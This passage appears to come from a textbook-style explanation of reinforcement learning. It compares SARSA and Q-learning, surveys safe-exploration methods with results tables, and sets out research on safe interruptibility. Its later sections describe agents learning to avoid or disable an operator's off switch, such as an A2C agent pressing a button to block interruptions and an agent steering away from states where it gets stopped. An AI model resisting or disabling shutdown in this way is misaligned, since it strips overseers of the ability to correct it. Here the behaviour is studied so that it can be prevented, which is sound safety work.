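Singh and colleagues had already used a construction similar to the surrogate approach, which Shani and colleagues describe as new, as far as they know. To prove that SARSA finds the best policy under constant exploration, Singh and colleagues defined an "alternate" decision process in which each action is a complete ranking of the original actions. The agent then executes each original action with a fixed probability that depends on its rank, and higher ranks are never less likely than lower ones. This covers ε-greedy exploration and agents that pick the second-best action more often than the worst. Shani and colleagues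 add arbitrary exploration policies, the bound, the result about making fewer mistakes and tests with neural networks.

Neither proof covers Boltzmann exploration, another common method. In it, the probability of each action rises with its estimated value, so the rate of mistakes changes whenever the estimates do. Singh and colleagues note that this falls outside their class, and Littman and Szepesvári note that Boltzmann averages are not non-expansions. An agent can treat its mistakes as noise in the world only if their probabilities don't depend on how good it thinks each action is.

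### Results on games and simulated robots

Shani and colleagues tested both approaches on five Atari games, chosen because one wrong move can end the episode, as on the cliff. The baseline was Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a deep neural network. The agents acted at random 1% of the time in training and 0.1% of the time in testing. They also ran six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the agent controls a simulated body such as a walking robot. The baseline there was DDPG, a related method for continuous actions, with Gaussian noise in training and none in testing. In both cases the researchers changed only the learning rules, without tuning any other settings.

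The table gives average rewards. "Executed" is the expected approach and "Chosen" is the surrogate approach.

| Task | Baseline, training | Executed, training | Chosen, training | Baseline, test | Executed, test | Chosen, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 350 | 356 | 357 | 402 | 390 | 392 |
| Fishing Derby | −45 | −35 | −8 | −37 | −19 | −3 |
| Frostbite | 1,191 | 794 | 1,908 | 1,720 | 1,638 | 2,686 |
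| Q*bert | 13,221 | 13,431 | 14,240 | 15,627 | 15,780 | 16,082 |
| River Raid | 8,602 | 8,811 | 11,476 | 9,049 | 9,491 | 12,846 |
| Ant | 809 | 1,013 | 993 | 1,611 | 1,924 | 1,754 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,255 | 2,634 | 3,848 | 2,729 | 3,147 | 4,579 |
| Hopper | 1,864 | 1,866 | 2,566 | 3,099 | 3,071 | 3,037 |
| Humanoid | 1,281 | 1,416 | 1,703 | 1,688 | 1,994 | 2,154 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 694 | 882 | 998 | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
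| Walker | 1,722 | 2,144 | 2,587 | 3,031 | 3,315 | 3,501 |

Recording the chosen actions did better than the baseline on all eleven tasks in training and on nine in testing, with slightly lower test scores on Breakout and Hopper. Hopper fits the pattern expected from the cliff walk, with a large gain while the agent explores and a small loss afterwards, although the difference in test scores is within the margin of error. Shani and colleagues warn that planning for mistakes can hurt in Atari games because most of them require great accuracy.

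The expected approach did much worse on Atari, even though the two approaches have the same best policy in theory. In training, its confidence interval overlapped with the baseline's in four of the five games, and in the fifth, Frostbite, it scored a third lower. In River Raid, recording chosen actions raised the training score by 33%, while the expected approach raised it by 2%. Both methods make the same forecast of future mistakes, so a better forecast can't explain this difference. Some of the gain must come from another effect of recording chosen actions on how the network learns, so the table is weaker evidence for planning around mistakes than it first appears.

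The test scores are also surprising, because the agents that planned for mistakes usually did better in testing too, whereas in the cliff walk Q-learning did better once exploration stopped. One likely reason is that the neural networks never reached the exact values that the cliff walk's tables can reach. Shani and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps falling off the cliff collects poor experience, which slows its learning of the optimal policy.

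### When exploration fades

If ε shrinks toward zero, the surrogate problem turns back into the original one, and the bias term shrinks with it.

As the previous section mentioned, Singh and colleagues proved that SARSA then learns an optimal policy. Their theorem covers finite decision processes in which the agent can get from every state to every other, and it requires SARSA to keep its estimates in a table. The estimates converge to Q∗ with probability 1 if the following conditions hold:

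- The agent tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
- Its policy becomes greedy in the limit.
- The step sizes for each state and action add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
- The rewards have finite variance.

The first two conditions together are called GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The proof shows that SARSA is Q-learning with an error that vanishes. SARSA's target equals Q-learning's target plus γ · [Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b)], which is zero whenever the next action is greedy. The average of this extra term therefore shrinks to zero as exploration fades, provided that the estimates stay bounded. The proof shows that they do by placing them between the estimates of two other learners, one that uses the maximum over next actions and one that uses the minimum.

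The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes, and it can take extremely long. Suppose the agent at the fork explores there too, using the c/n schedule from the previous section with c = 0.5. It already knows the values of Long, Step and Jump, and its first trip by Short ends in a jump. If it averages the results of its trips, it needs 24 more trips by Short, all without a jump, before its estimate for Short rises above −6. But it now takes Short only when it explores, which happens about three or four times in a million trips on this schedule. SARSA will eventually learn to take Short, but too slowly to be practical. To find the optimal route within a reasonable time, a designer has to reduce exploration more slowly and accept more jumps.

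### Scoring half-finished solutions

Similar choices arise in training language models to solve mathematics problems step by step. Scoring a half-finished solution requires an assumption about how the model will finish it. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, has a model complete each partial solution several times and compares the final answers with the known correct one. Its soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise.

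The soft label is an on-policy value. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the soft label estimates the return when the model continues as it usually does, mistakes included. The hard label is closer to Q-learning's maximum, because it scores a partial solution by its best known continuation. It also depends on the number of attempts. If each completion succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With eight attempts, a partial solution with p = 0.3 gets a hard label of 1 about 94% of the time, and one with p = 0.9 almost always does. The hard label therefore barely separates the two, although their soft labels are about 0.3 and 0.9.

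How people will use the model determines which label gives the more realistic forecast. If the model gets one attempt at each problem, the soft label predicts its success rate. If it makes eight attempts and a reliable checker picks out a correct one if there is one, the average hard label predicts the success rate exactly.

The surrogate construction doesn't carry over directly to language models. It needs a fixed source of mistakes, separate from the agent's choices, but a language model's good and bad steps come from the same network. Each round of training changes both, so a trainer has to sample new completions to find out how often the model now makes mistakes.

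## Does predicting its own mistakes make an agent explore safely?

An agent explores safely if it respects safety limits both while it is learning and afterwards. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe the problem this way in *AI Safety Gridworlds* and mention several possible formal definitions. For example, the agent might have to keep a positive distance from a hazard at every step, or always be able to return to a safe state with high probability.

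Accurately predicting its own mistakes helps an agent explore safely once it has learned where the danger is. Over 500 episodes of the cliff walk with ε = 0.1, an agent falls roughly 160 times on the edge route and 14 times on SARSA's top-row route.

Predicting its own mistakes doesn't help an agent avoid them until it has learned what they lead to. Its policy determines how likely each mistake is, but it can learn the consequences only from experience, so SARSA learns about a cliff by falling off it. If its estimates start at zero, even greedy choices lead it off the edge. Every reward on the cliff walk is negative, so an untried action with an estimate of 0 looks better than any action the agent has tried. A greedy learner will therefore try all four directions, including down, within its first four visits to a square on the edge. With a small step size, one fall from a square may not be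 enough to prevent another, because it moves the estimate only part of the way to the true value of about −121.

SARSA also doesn't limit how often the agent may fall. At the fork with ε = 0.05 on the ledge, the agent will keep taking Short, and it will jump on one trip in forty however long it trains.

SARSA learns a safety margin suited to the exploration rate it was trained with, so if exploration suddenly stops, it stays farther from the edge than it needs to. If exploration fades while it is still learning, its path moves back to the edge, leaving no margin for dangers it has not met, such as a worn wheel that makes it skid.

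### Island navigation

Leike and colleagues tested two agents on a small grid that represents an island. A robot has to reach a goal without entering the water, which breaks it and ends the episode. At every step, the robot receives its distance from the nearest water, and it is supposed to keep this number above zero even while it learns.

A2C, an on-policy method, and Rainbow, an off-policy extension of Q-learning with neural networks, each trained for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Both ignored the distance signal because neither algorithm has a mechanism for using it.

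A2C and Rainbow differ in many ways besides being on-policy and off-policy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that difference. But the results show that an agent can receive exactly the information it needs to stay safe and still not use it. Several families of methods add a mechanism for using that information.

### Setting a limit on cost

One approach is to give the agent a second signal, called the cost, and a limit d on its expected total:

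```
maximize expected total reward   subject to   expected total cost ≤ d
```

This is a constrained Markov decision process. Most methods for solving it use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, as an adjustable weight on cost. The agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost. The algorithm raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

Suppose that each jump at the fork has a cost of 1, that ε is 0.05 on the ledge, and that the designer allows one jump per 100 trips, so d = 0.01. Short has an average return of −4.475 and an expected cost of 0.025. Long has a return of −6 and no cost. The two are equally good when λ = 1.525 / 0.025 = 61. Below 61, the agent takes Short and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Above 61, it takes Long and λ falls. The agent therefore switches between the two, taking Short on about 40% of trips, which brings the average cost to the limit of 0.01.

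Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, suggest that this switching is one reason such learners repeatedly break their limits. They add a second multiplier that doesn't fall when the agent becomes safe, so the penalty returns at full strength if the agent becomes unsafe again. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related problem on a navigation task, where a learner with a multiplier broke its constraint by a wide margin during training, whether λ started at 0 or 4. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which allows only small policy updates and checks each one against the constraint, stayed safe.

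The limit applies only to the average cost. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) points out that a constraint on expected cost doesn't rule out unsafe events. The learner also still has to incur costs to find out where they occur.

A cost estimate, like a reward estimate, depends on an assumption about the agent's future behavior. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) notes that on-policy methods naturally apply the same limit in training and testing, while off-policy methods do not. At the fork, an off-policy learner with a greedy target policy would predict no jumps and conclude that it was within its limit, but with ε = 0.05 it would still jump on one trip in forty. An agent that predicts its own behavior realistically avoids this error, but the prediction only helps if the agent has a limit to compare it with.

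### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield is a filter that checks each action before the agent executes it and replaces any that are too dangerous. Goodall and Belardinelli's version also trains a backup policy whose only aim is to avoid unsafe states. For each proposed action, the shield estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. It allows the action only if this probability is below a small limit for that step. The limits for all steps add up to no more than the total risk the designer accepts.

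This probability is a kind of action value, with the backup policy as its target policy. It is an unrealistic forecast, because the agent will usually go on pursuing its own goals, but the shield can make it accurate at any time by handing control to the backup policy. An earlier method, Recovery RL, instead forecasts what the agent and its backup will do together. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this can make Recovery RL block more actions than necessary.

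The shield's initial safety depends on what the designer already knows. If the designer can supply all the transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step. If the shield has to estimate them, the guarantee requires many visits to every action in every state, and the number grows with the square of the shield's prediction horizon. Those visits include stepping off the cliff, so a shield that starts without any transition probabilities has the same problem as SARSA.

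A designer can also obtain a backup controller separately. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to walk. A pretrained controller took over whenever a robot strayed too far from upright. They compared this method with CPO and with PPO, a widely used on-policy method with no safety mechanism. The table shows the average number of falls during training over ten random seeds.

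| Simulated robot | PPO | CPO | With recovery controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 17 | 15 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 838 | 866 |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 37,364 | 830 |

PPO still fell thousands of times, even though it evaluates the policy it is following. CPO had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, but on the Go1, a four-legged robot, it ended up at 0.96, so it fell in nearly every episode.

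Training the recovery controller also involved falls. When Daneshmand and colleagues add these to the falls from a single training run, the reduction in falls compared with PPO shrinks from 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant, and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. On another simulated robot, weak controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO, which had no recovery controller.

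A shield or recovery controller also changes the data the agent learns from. The effect depends partly on which action the agent records, as it did with exploratory mistakes on the ledge.

### Pessimistic estimates

Just as Q-learning tends to overestimate reward, a learner that looks for low-cost actions tends to underestimate cost, because it favors actions whose estimates happen to be too low. Li and colleagues identify this bias as a major reason off-policy learners exceed their limits.

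The usual remedy is to make the cost estimates pessimistic. A designer can train several estimators and add to their mean a margin that grows with their disagreement. Suppose three estimators predict costs of 2, 4 and 9 for the same action. Their mean is 5, but the mean plus one standard deviation is about 8, so a learner with a limit of 6 would avoid the action. Li and colleagues also have each estimator predict a range of possible costs, and they discard the lowest predictions before averaging.

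Estimators tend to differ most where they have little data, so pessimism can make an agent careful before its first accident, whereas SARSA becomes cautious only after accidents. But if costs are rare, all the estimators may give a value near zero because their training data doesn't include any costs yet. In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, the learners underestimated cost early in training and exceeded their cost limits.

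Caution can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In a simulated overtaking task, one risk-averse method had 97 collisions in 2,000 test drives, about half as many as a standard off-policy learner, but it ran out of time in 887 drives.

### Learning from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent avoids accidents during training by learning from a log of someone else's behavior instead of acting. Q-learning can use such a log because it is off-policy, but the maximum in its update causes a serious problem.

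Suppose a careful operator has taken Short 1,000 times and always chosen Step on the ledge. The log contains no jumps, so the agent's estimate for Jump stays at its starting value, say 0, while its estimate for Step settles at −1. The Q-learning update takes the maximum, 0, and values Short at −1 when its true value is −2. When the designer deploys the agent, it takes Short and then jumps, for a return of −101. An agent that learned by acting would discover the mistake on its first jump, but more training on the log would never correct it.

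The SARSA update uses the logged next action and correctly values Short at −2. The agent is still unsafe, because at the ledge it prefers Jump, valued at 0, to Step, valued at −1. With neural networks, the starting value matters less, but the network can assign arbitrary values to actions it has never seen, and the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) reviews several remedies. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of actions outside the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers only actions similar to those in the data. BEAR keeps the learned policy close to the one that produced the data.

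Lim and colleagues themselves penalize the target policy for departing from the behavior policy, written here as μ. This is equivalent to replacing the maximum with a weighted formula:

```
target = r + γ · τ · ln Σ_b μ(b | s′) · exp( Q(s′, b) / τ )
```

An action that the behavior policy μ never takes has zero weight, so on the ledge only Step counts, and the target for Short is −2. τ sets how idealized the forecast is. When τ is close to 0, the formula gives the highest value among the actions that μ takes, and when τ is large, it gives their average, which is the value of continuing as the operator did.

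Staying close to the data makes the estimates more reliable, but it makes the agent safe only if the behavior in the data was safe. Lim and colleagues assume that it was. Daneshmand and colleagues note that collecting the data can also involve failures, so offline learning may just move the accidents to an earlier stage.

### Is SARSA safer in recent tests?

Teaching material still often describes SARSA as safer than Q-learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the cliff walk to show that SARSA learns a safer path, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an exercise on where SARSA might be safer than Q-learning. SARSA does settle on a safer path when exploration continues at a high enough rate, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't support a general rule that it has fewer accidents during training.

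Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods directly, on a version of the cliff walk with traps that force the agent down into the cliff. SARSA had more failures on average in all three settings:

| Setting | SARSA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7 grid, low uncertainty | 72.74 | 61.46 |
| 10 × 7 grid, high uncertainty | 196.94 | 77.56 |
| 30 × 21 grid, high uncertainty | 523.64 | 362.66 |

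Slow learning probably explains part of this. On the largest grid, SARSA's average return over the last 20 episodes was −177, against 42 for Q-learning, so SARSA had apparently not found a good route. An agent that is still wandering near a cliff falls often, however well it predicts its own mistakes. The paper doesn't report an exploration rate, and at a low rate the two methods would choose similar routes. The counts may also be unreliable, because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how much its own method reduced failures.

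Studies with neural networks also compare on-policy and off-policy learning, but with other algorithms. Li and colleagues trained several constrained learners to drive in simulated traffic for 512,000 steps. The on-policy learner, CPPOPID, had 3,697 collisions and off-road incidents during training on the overtaking task, 4,969 at an intersection and 5,513 at a T-junction. SACLag, a standard off-policy learner, had 1,570, 1,755 and 1,965 on the same tasks. Off-policy methods can reuse old experience many times, so they can learn more from each accident. However, each method had only one training run, and another off-policy method, which explored more boldly, had over 3,200 incidents on every task. So how an agent explores can matter about as much as whether it learns on-policy.

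Liu and colleagues tested whether agents kept to a cost limit of 25 after training on eight simulated robot tasks. They trained every method with five random seeds and the same number of steps.

| Method | Type | Tasks with average cost over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | On-policy | 6 |
| CUP | On-policy | 2 |
| SAC-Lag | Off-policy | 4 |
| TD3-Lag | Off-policy | 3 |
| Liu and colleagues' two methods | Off-policy | 0 |

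Neither type is consistently safer in this test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the on-policy methods might need more steps to reach stable performance. The test also measures safety only after training, while safe exploration includes safety during training.

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It tested on-policy and off-policy versions of the same constrained method on a pole-balancing task. On average over five seeds, both versions stayed within the safety limit throughout training and outperformed CPO. An off-policy version that reused old data and capped the weight of any one sample performed best.

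## Why does Q-learning ignore interruptions while SARSA learns to avoid them?

The shields in the previous section automatically replace an action that looks too dangerous. A human operator can do the same by pressing a stop button or taking over the controls. This interruption is an override, because the agent executes a different action from the one its policy chose. An agent that keeps learning may learn to prevent interruptions, for example by avoiding the places where they happen or disabling the button.

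In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked which learning algorithms learn to avoid interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for fetching a box is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The person only meant to get the robot out of the rain, but the interruptions changed the task.

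### Interrupting the policy, not the world

The warehouse robot treats a shutdown as part of the outdoor environment, like rain. Orseau and Armstrong instead take interruptions out of the task by modelling them as temporary changes to the agent's policy. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving" or "step away from the edge", while the states, rewards and transition probabilities stay the same. To the agent, it looks as if it had chosen these actions itself.

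```
INT_θ(π)(a | s) = θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s)  +  (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)
```

Here π is the agent's own policy, which Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy, and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is the probability that the agent should be interrupted in state s. The number θ, between 0 and 1, limits how often the agent follows the interruption policy. If I(s) = 1 and θ = 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its own policy otherwise.

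θ does not describe how often people press the button. It is the probability that the button works once someone has pressed it, and it must rise toward 1 as the agent learns. It can't start at 1, because if the button always worked and the operator always pressed it in some state, the agent would never find out what its other actions do there.

### What safe interruptibility requires

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns the behavior that would be optimal if no interruption ever came again. To make this exact, suppose that an agent has been learning under interruptions up to time t, and call its history so far h_t. Now suppose the interruptions stop for good. The test compares the value of letting the agent carry on by itself with the value of handing control to an optimal policy at that moment:

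```
V(optimal policy, after h_t) − V(base policy, after h_t) → 0   as t → ∞
```

The agent passes if, for every choice of I and every interruption policy, this difference shrinks to zero with probability 1 under some sequence of θ that rises to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average difference over time shrinks to zero. Both policies start from the same history because the agent may have made mistakes it can't undo, and these should not count against it.

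The test ignores how much reward the agent collects while the interruptions continue. An agent can therefore fail by adapting to them too well.

### A two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong show this with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action B gives 0.9 and leads back to state 1. In state 2, A gives 1 and B gives 0. The operator interrupts only in state 2, by forcing the agent to take B.

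Without interruptions, the best policy is to take A every time. It earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Always taking B in state 1 earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8.

Interruptions lower the value of taking A. The agent earns 1 on its first step. On its second step, in state 2, it earns 1 only if the operator doesn't interrupt, and this reward counts half. From the third step on, it can earn at most 0.5 in total:

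```
value of always taking A  ≤  1 + 0.5 · (1 − θ) + 0.5  =  2 − 0.5θ
```

When θ is 0.5 or more, the value is below 1.75, because later interruptions lower it further. An agent that maximizes reward will take B in state 1, for 1.8. It then never enters state 2, so the operator never interrupts it again.

This agent earns as much as it can while the interruptions continue, but it fails the test. If the interruptions ended, it would keep earning 1.8 forever when it could earn 2. An agent that always takes A passes the test, although it earns less during the interruptions.

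### Why Q-learning passes

When the operator forces B in state 2, the Q-learner receives a reward of 0 and uses it to update its estimate for B, the action it executed. Its estimate for A in state 2 doesn't change. When it next updates its estimate for A in state 1, it uses the highest estimate in state 2, which is the one for A, whether or not the operator let it take A.

| | Action A | Action B |
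|---|---|---|
| Q-learning's value in state 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Q-learning's value in state 2 | 2 | 1 |

None of these numbers depends on θ. However often the operator interrupts, the Q-learner still prefers A in state 1.

The general proof relies on the fact that Q-learning can learn Q∗ under any behavior policy that keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions change only the behavior policy, so Q-learning is safely interruptible if the interrupted agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often and its base policy becomes greedy in the limit. The proof's other conditions are close to those under which SARSA converges as exploration fades.

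As on the cliff, the maximum makes the Q-learner's forecast too optimistic. When θ is close to 1, the Q-learner predicts a return of 2 from state 1 and gets at most about 1.5. But here the designer wants the agent to leave interruptions out of its plans, so the error is useful.

### Why SARSA fails

SARSA's target uses the next action the agent actually takes, which in state 2 may be the B that the operator forced. On average, its estimates settle where they satisfy this equation, in which E averages over the possible next states:

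```
Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[ θ·I(s′) · Σ_b π_INT(b | s′) · Q(s′, b)  +  (1 − θ·I(s′)) · max_b Q(s′, b) ]
```

This has the same form as the target that Shani and colleagues used to plan for exploratory mistakes, with the interruption policy replacing the exploration policy and θ·I(s′) replacing ε. SARSA treats the operator's overrides the same way it treats its own random exploratory actions, and it learns to avoid states where either is likely to lose reward.

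Exploration can fade, and SARSA then converges to an optimal policy. But the probability that the agent obeys an interruption has to rise to 1, so the penalty for entering state 2 grows. In the limit, SARSA values A in state 1 at no more than 1.5 and B at 1.8, so it takes B. Orseau and Armstrong use this example to prove that SARSA is not safely interruptible, even under the weaker test.

A designer could avoid the problem by training SARSA without interruptions, freezing its policy and only then connecting the button. But Orseau and Armstrong consider agents that keep learning as their surroundings change, so people interrupt these agents while they are still learning.

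### Repairing SARSA

SARSA needs only a small change to pass the test. The modified version, Safe-SARSA, still executes the operator's action, but for the update it draws a next action from its own base policy:

```
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],   with a′ drawn from the base policy
```

The agent may never execute a′. Its estimates now converge to the values they would reach without interruptions, whatever θ is, so Safe-SARSA is safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning. While the interruptions continue, its behavior policy differs from its target policy, so it is no longer strictly on-policy.

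An older idea of Armstrong's gives the same result by paying the agent for what each interruption makes it lose. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calculate the payment as the value the agent expected under its old policy minus the value it expects under the new one. For SARSA this comes to:

```
compensation = γ · [ Q(s′, the agent's own next action) − Q(s′, the forced action) ]
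```

The compensating reward for an interruption is always zero in Q-learning, because its estimate for the next state doesn't depend on which action comes next. A compensating reward that was too small would leave the agent with a reason to avoid interruptions, and one that was too large would teach it to seek them.

Suppose the agent takes A in state 1, the operator forces B in state 2, and the agent already has the correct uninterrupted estimates for state 2, which are 2 for A and 1 for B. The methods then use these targets for A in state 1:

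| Method | Next action in the update | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA | B, which the operator forced | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| SARSA with compensation | B, plus a payment of 0.5 | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| Safe-SARSA | A, from its own policy | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Q-learning | A, which has the highest estimate | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

(Safe-SARSA will occasionally draw B as an exploratory action, but this becomes rarer as exploration fades.)

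Compensation also works when the operator changes the agent's goal instead of its actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot adds up its rewards from both jobs, it does best by giving everyone a wristband. This earns it 0.99 per guest on average, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. A compensating reward at the moment it changes jobs cancels whatever it stands to gain at the bar, so it has no reason to give wristbands to guests who don't look old enough. One weakness they point out is that an agent able to delete the compensation would neither gain nor lose by doing so.

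### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues also tested how agents respond to an off switch. A warehouse robot must reach a goal through a narrow corridor, where one square interrupts it half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. Each step earns −1, the goal earns 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an interruption greatly lowers the robot's return. The robot can disable the interruptions by stepping on a button, but this makes its path longer.

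A robot that maximizes its reward will press the button. The designers want it to take the direct path and accept interruptions, so their safety score counts only the episodes without an interruption. The robot never sees this score.

As Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts, Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, did not learn to press the button, while A2C, the on-policy method, did. As with the island robot, the comparison alone doesn't show that the maximum in Rainbow's update caused the difference.

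However, Leike and colleagues found that the result depended on which action Rainbow recorded, and they had to change its code. When the robot chose to go left and the interruption replaced this with up, Rainbow had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left from that square often leaves the robot stuck, which would give it a good reason to press the button.

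In the ledge example, recording the chosen action made a Q-learner plan for its own mistakes. If the agent has an off switch, recording the chosen action would also make it plan for the operator's interruptions and try to prevent them. A designer who wants an agent to be careful about its own slips but indifferent to the operator's overrides therefore has to record the chosen action after a slip and the executed action after an override.

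### When several agents learn at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely, since this keeps both cars moving fast. Adam then doesn't dare to brake even when snow on the road makes it necessary.

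Orseau and Armstrong's test doesn't carry over to this situation, because what is optimal for one car depends on what the other has learned, and several agents that learn together may never settle on an optimal policy. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at the individual updates. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two requirements:

- Interruptions must not stop the agents from trying every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
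- Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probabilities of the possible new estimates must not depend on θ.

The update rules of Q-learning and Safe-SARSA satisfy the second requirement for a single agent. Ordinary SARSA's update rule does not, because the next action it uses depends on θ.

With several agents, the result depends on what each one can observe. If every agent sees what all the others do and learns a value for each combination of actions, Q-learning agents meet the definition, because a forced action is part of a combination whose value they already track. But the tables of values grow quickly. With ten agents and four actions each, every agent needs more than a million entries per state.

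Agents that track only their own actions don't meet the definition, even if they use Q-learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the second agent has learned to prefer 0, the first agent almost always earns 1 by playing 0 when there are no interruptions. With interruptions, its chance of earning 1 by playing 0 is (1 − θ)(1 − ε/2), which falls to zero as θ rises to 1. The first agent can't see that the second was interrupted, so it learns that 0 is a bad choice. Q-learning's maximum excludes the agent's own forced actions from its forecast, but Q-learning treats the other agent's actions as part of the world.

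The fix is to tell every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted, and to leave the interrupted steps out of the learning data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this is enough. But discarding data can also cause bias. If a designer discarded every step that led into a certain state, the agents would learn as if they could never reach it. The proof works because an interruption depends only on the situation before the agents act, not on how the step turns out.

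### How soon does the guarantee hold?

The theorems describe an agent that explores forever, and they hold only in the limit. Interruptions make the exploration harder, because the agent tries an action of its own in a state only when it is both exploring and free of the operator. Suppose the operator presses the button on every visit to a state. Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that still works, where n is the number of visits to the state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1:

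```
ε = c / √n        θ = 1 − c′ / √n
```

The chance of a free exploratory action on the nth visit is then proportional to 1/n. These chances add up to infinity, so the agent keeps trying every action. If either ε or the button's failure rate fell much faster, the sum would be finite and the agent might never try some actions again.

The button must therefore be designed to fail sometimes. With c′ = 1, it has a 10% chance of failing on the hundredth visit and a 1% chance on the ten-thousandth. Another of their schedules, θ = 1 − c′/log t, depends only on the time t. With c′ = 1, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps, and would take around 10^43 steps to reach a 1% failure rate. A smaller c′ makes the button reliable sooner, but the agent then learns more slowly in the states where the operator interrupts. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that such slow schedules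 allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may be enough in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how fast θ can grow without losing the guarantee.

Until the estimates converge, interruptions can still affect what the agent does, because they change which states it visits and which estimates it corrects first. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-SARSA also assume a table of values, so they don't cover neural networks like Rainbow's.

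In principle, though, safe interruptibility doesn't require a small world. Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version for an ideal agent that could learn any deterministic environment a computer can simulate, although no real computer could run the agent. The agent follows the best policy for the first environment on a list of all such environments that fits its experience so far, and occasionally explores at random for a while. Because some of these exploration periods are not interrupted, the agent eventually rejects any environment on its list that would lead it to act badly.

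### What indifference leaves out

Acting as if no interruption will come again is sometimes the wrong behavior. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that the operator stops for an hour every night at 2 a.m. At 1:59, people would want it to put down whatever it is carrying, but a safely interruptible agent has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong suggest this may need a completely different solution.

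A safely interruptible agent also does not help to keep the button working. According to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Armstrong was a research associate, interruptibility formalizes one piece of a broader property called corrigibility. A corrigible agent recognizes that it may be flawed and helps the people who want to correct it, whereas a safely interruptible agent only lacks a reason to resist them. If the shortest path to its goal ran through the button's power cable, it would have no reason to go around.

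### When the interruption is part of the world

The theorem covers only interruptions that replace the agent's action. Suppose the operator in the two-state example cuts the power in state 2 instead of forcing B, so that the agent earns 0 there whatever it does. A now earns less on average in state 2, and no other action there earns more, so the maximum that Q-learning uses falls too. If the operator cuts the power at least half the time, Q-learning values A in state 1 at less than 1.75 and takes B, just as SARSA does. The warehouse robot that learned to stay out of the rain has the same problem.

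A small experiment by Möhn used interruptions of this kind. A cart had to balance a pole, and the program ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. Ending the episode removed all the reward the agent would have earned afterward, and no action could recover it. Möhn compared the cart's average position with its average in a version without interruptions, excluding everything in that version after the cart first crossed the 1-unit line.

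| Method | Average position without interruptions | Average position with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ), a version of SARSA | −0.056 | −0.116 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 |

Both agents stayed farther to the left when the program interrupted them, and Q-learning shifted slightly more. Möhn regarded the results as inconclusive, because the measurements took a long time to settle and made unexplained jumps. The results are still consistent with the theory, which doesn't guarantee that Q-learning will ignore interruptions here.

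### Policy search

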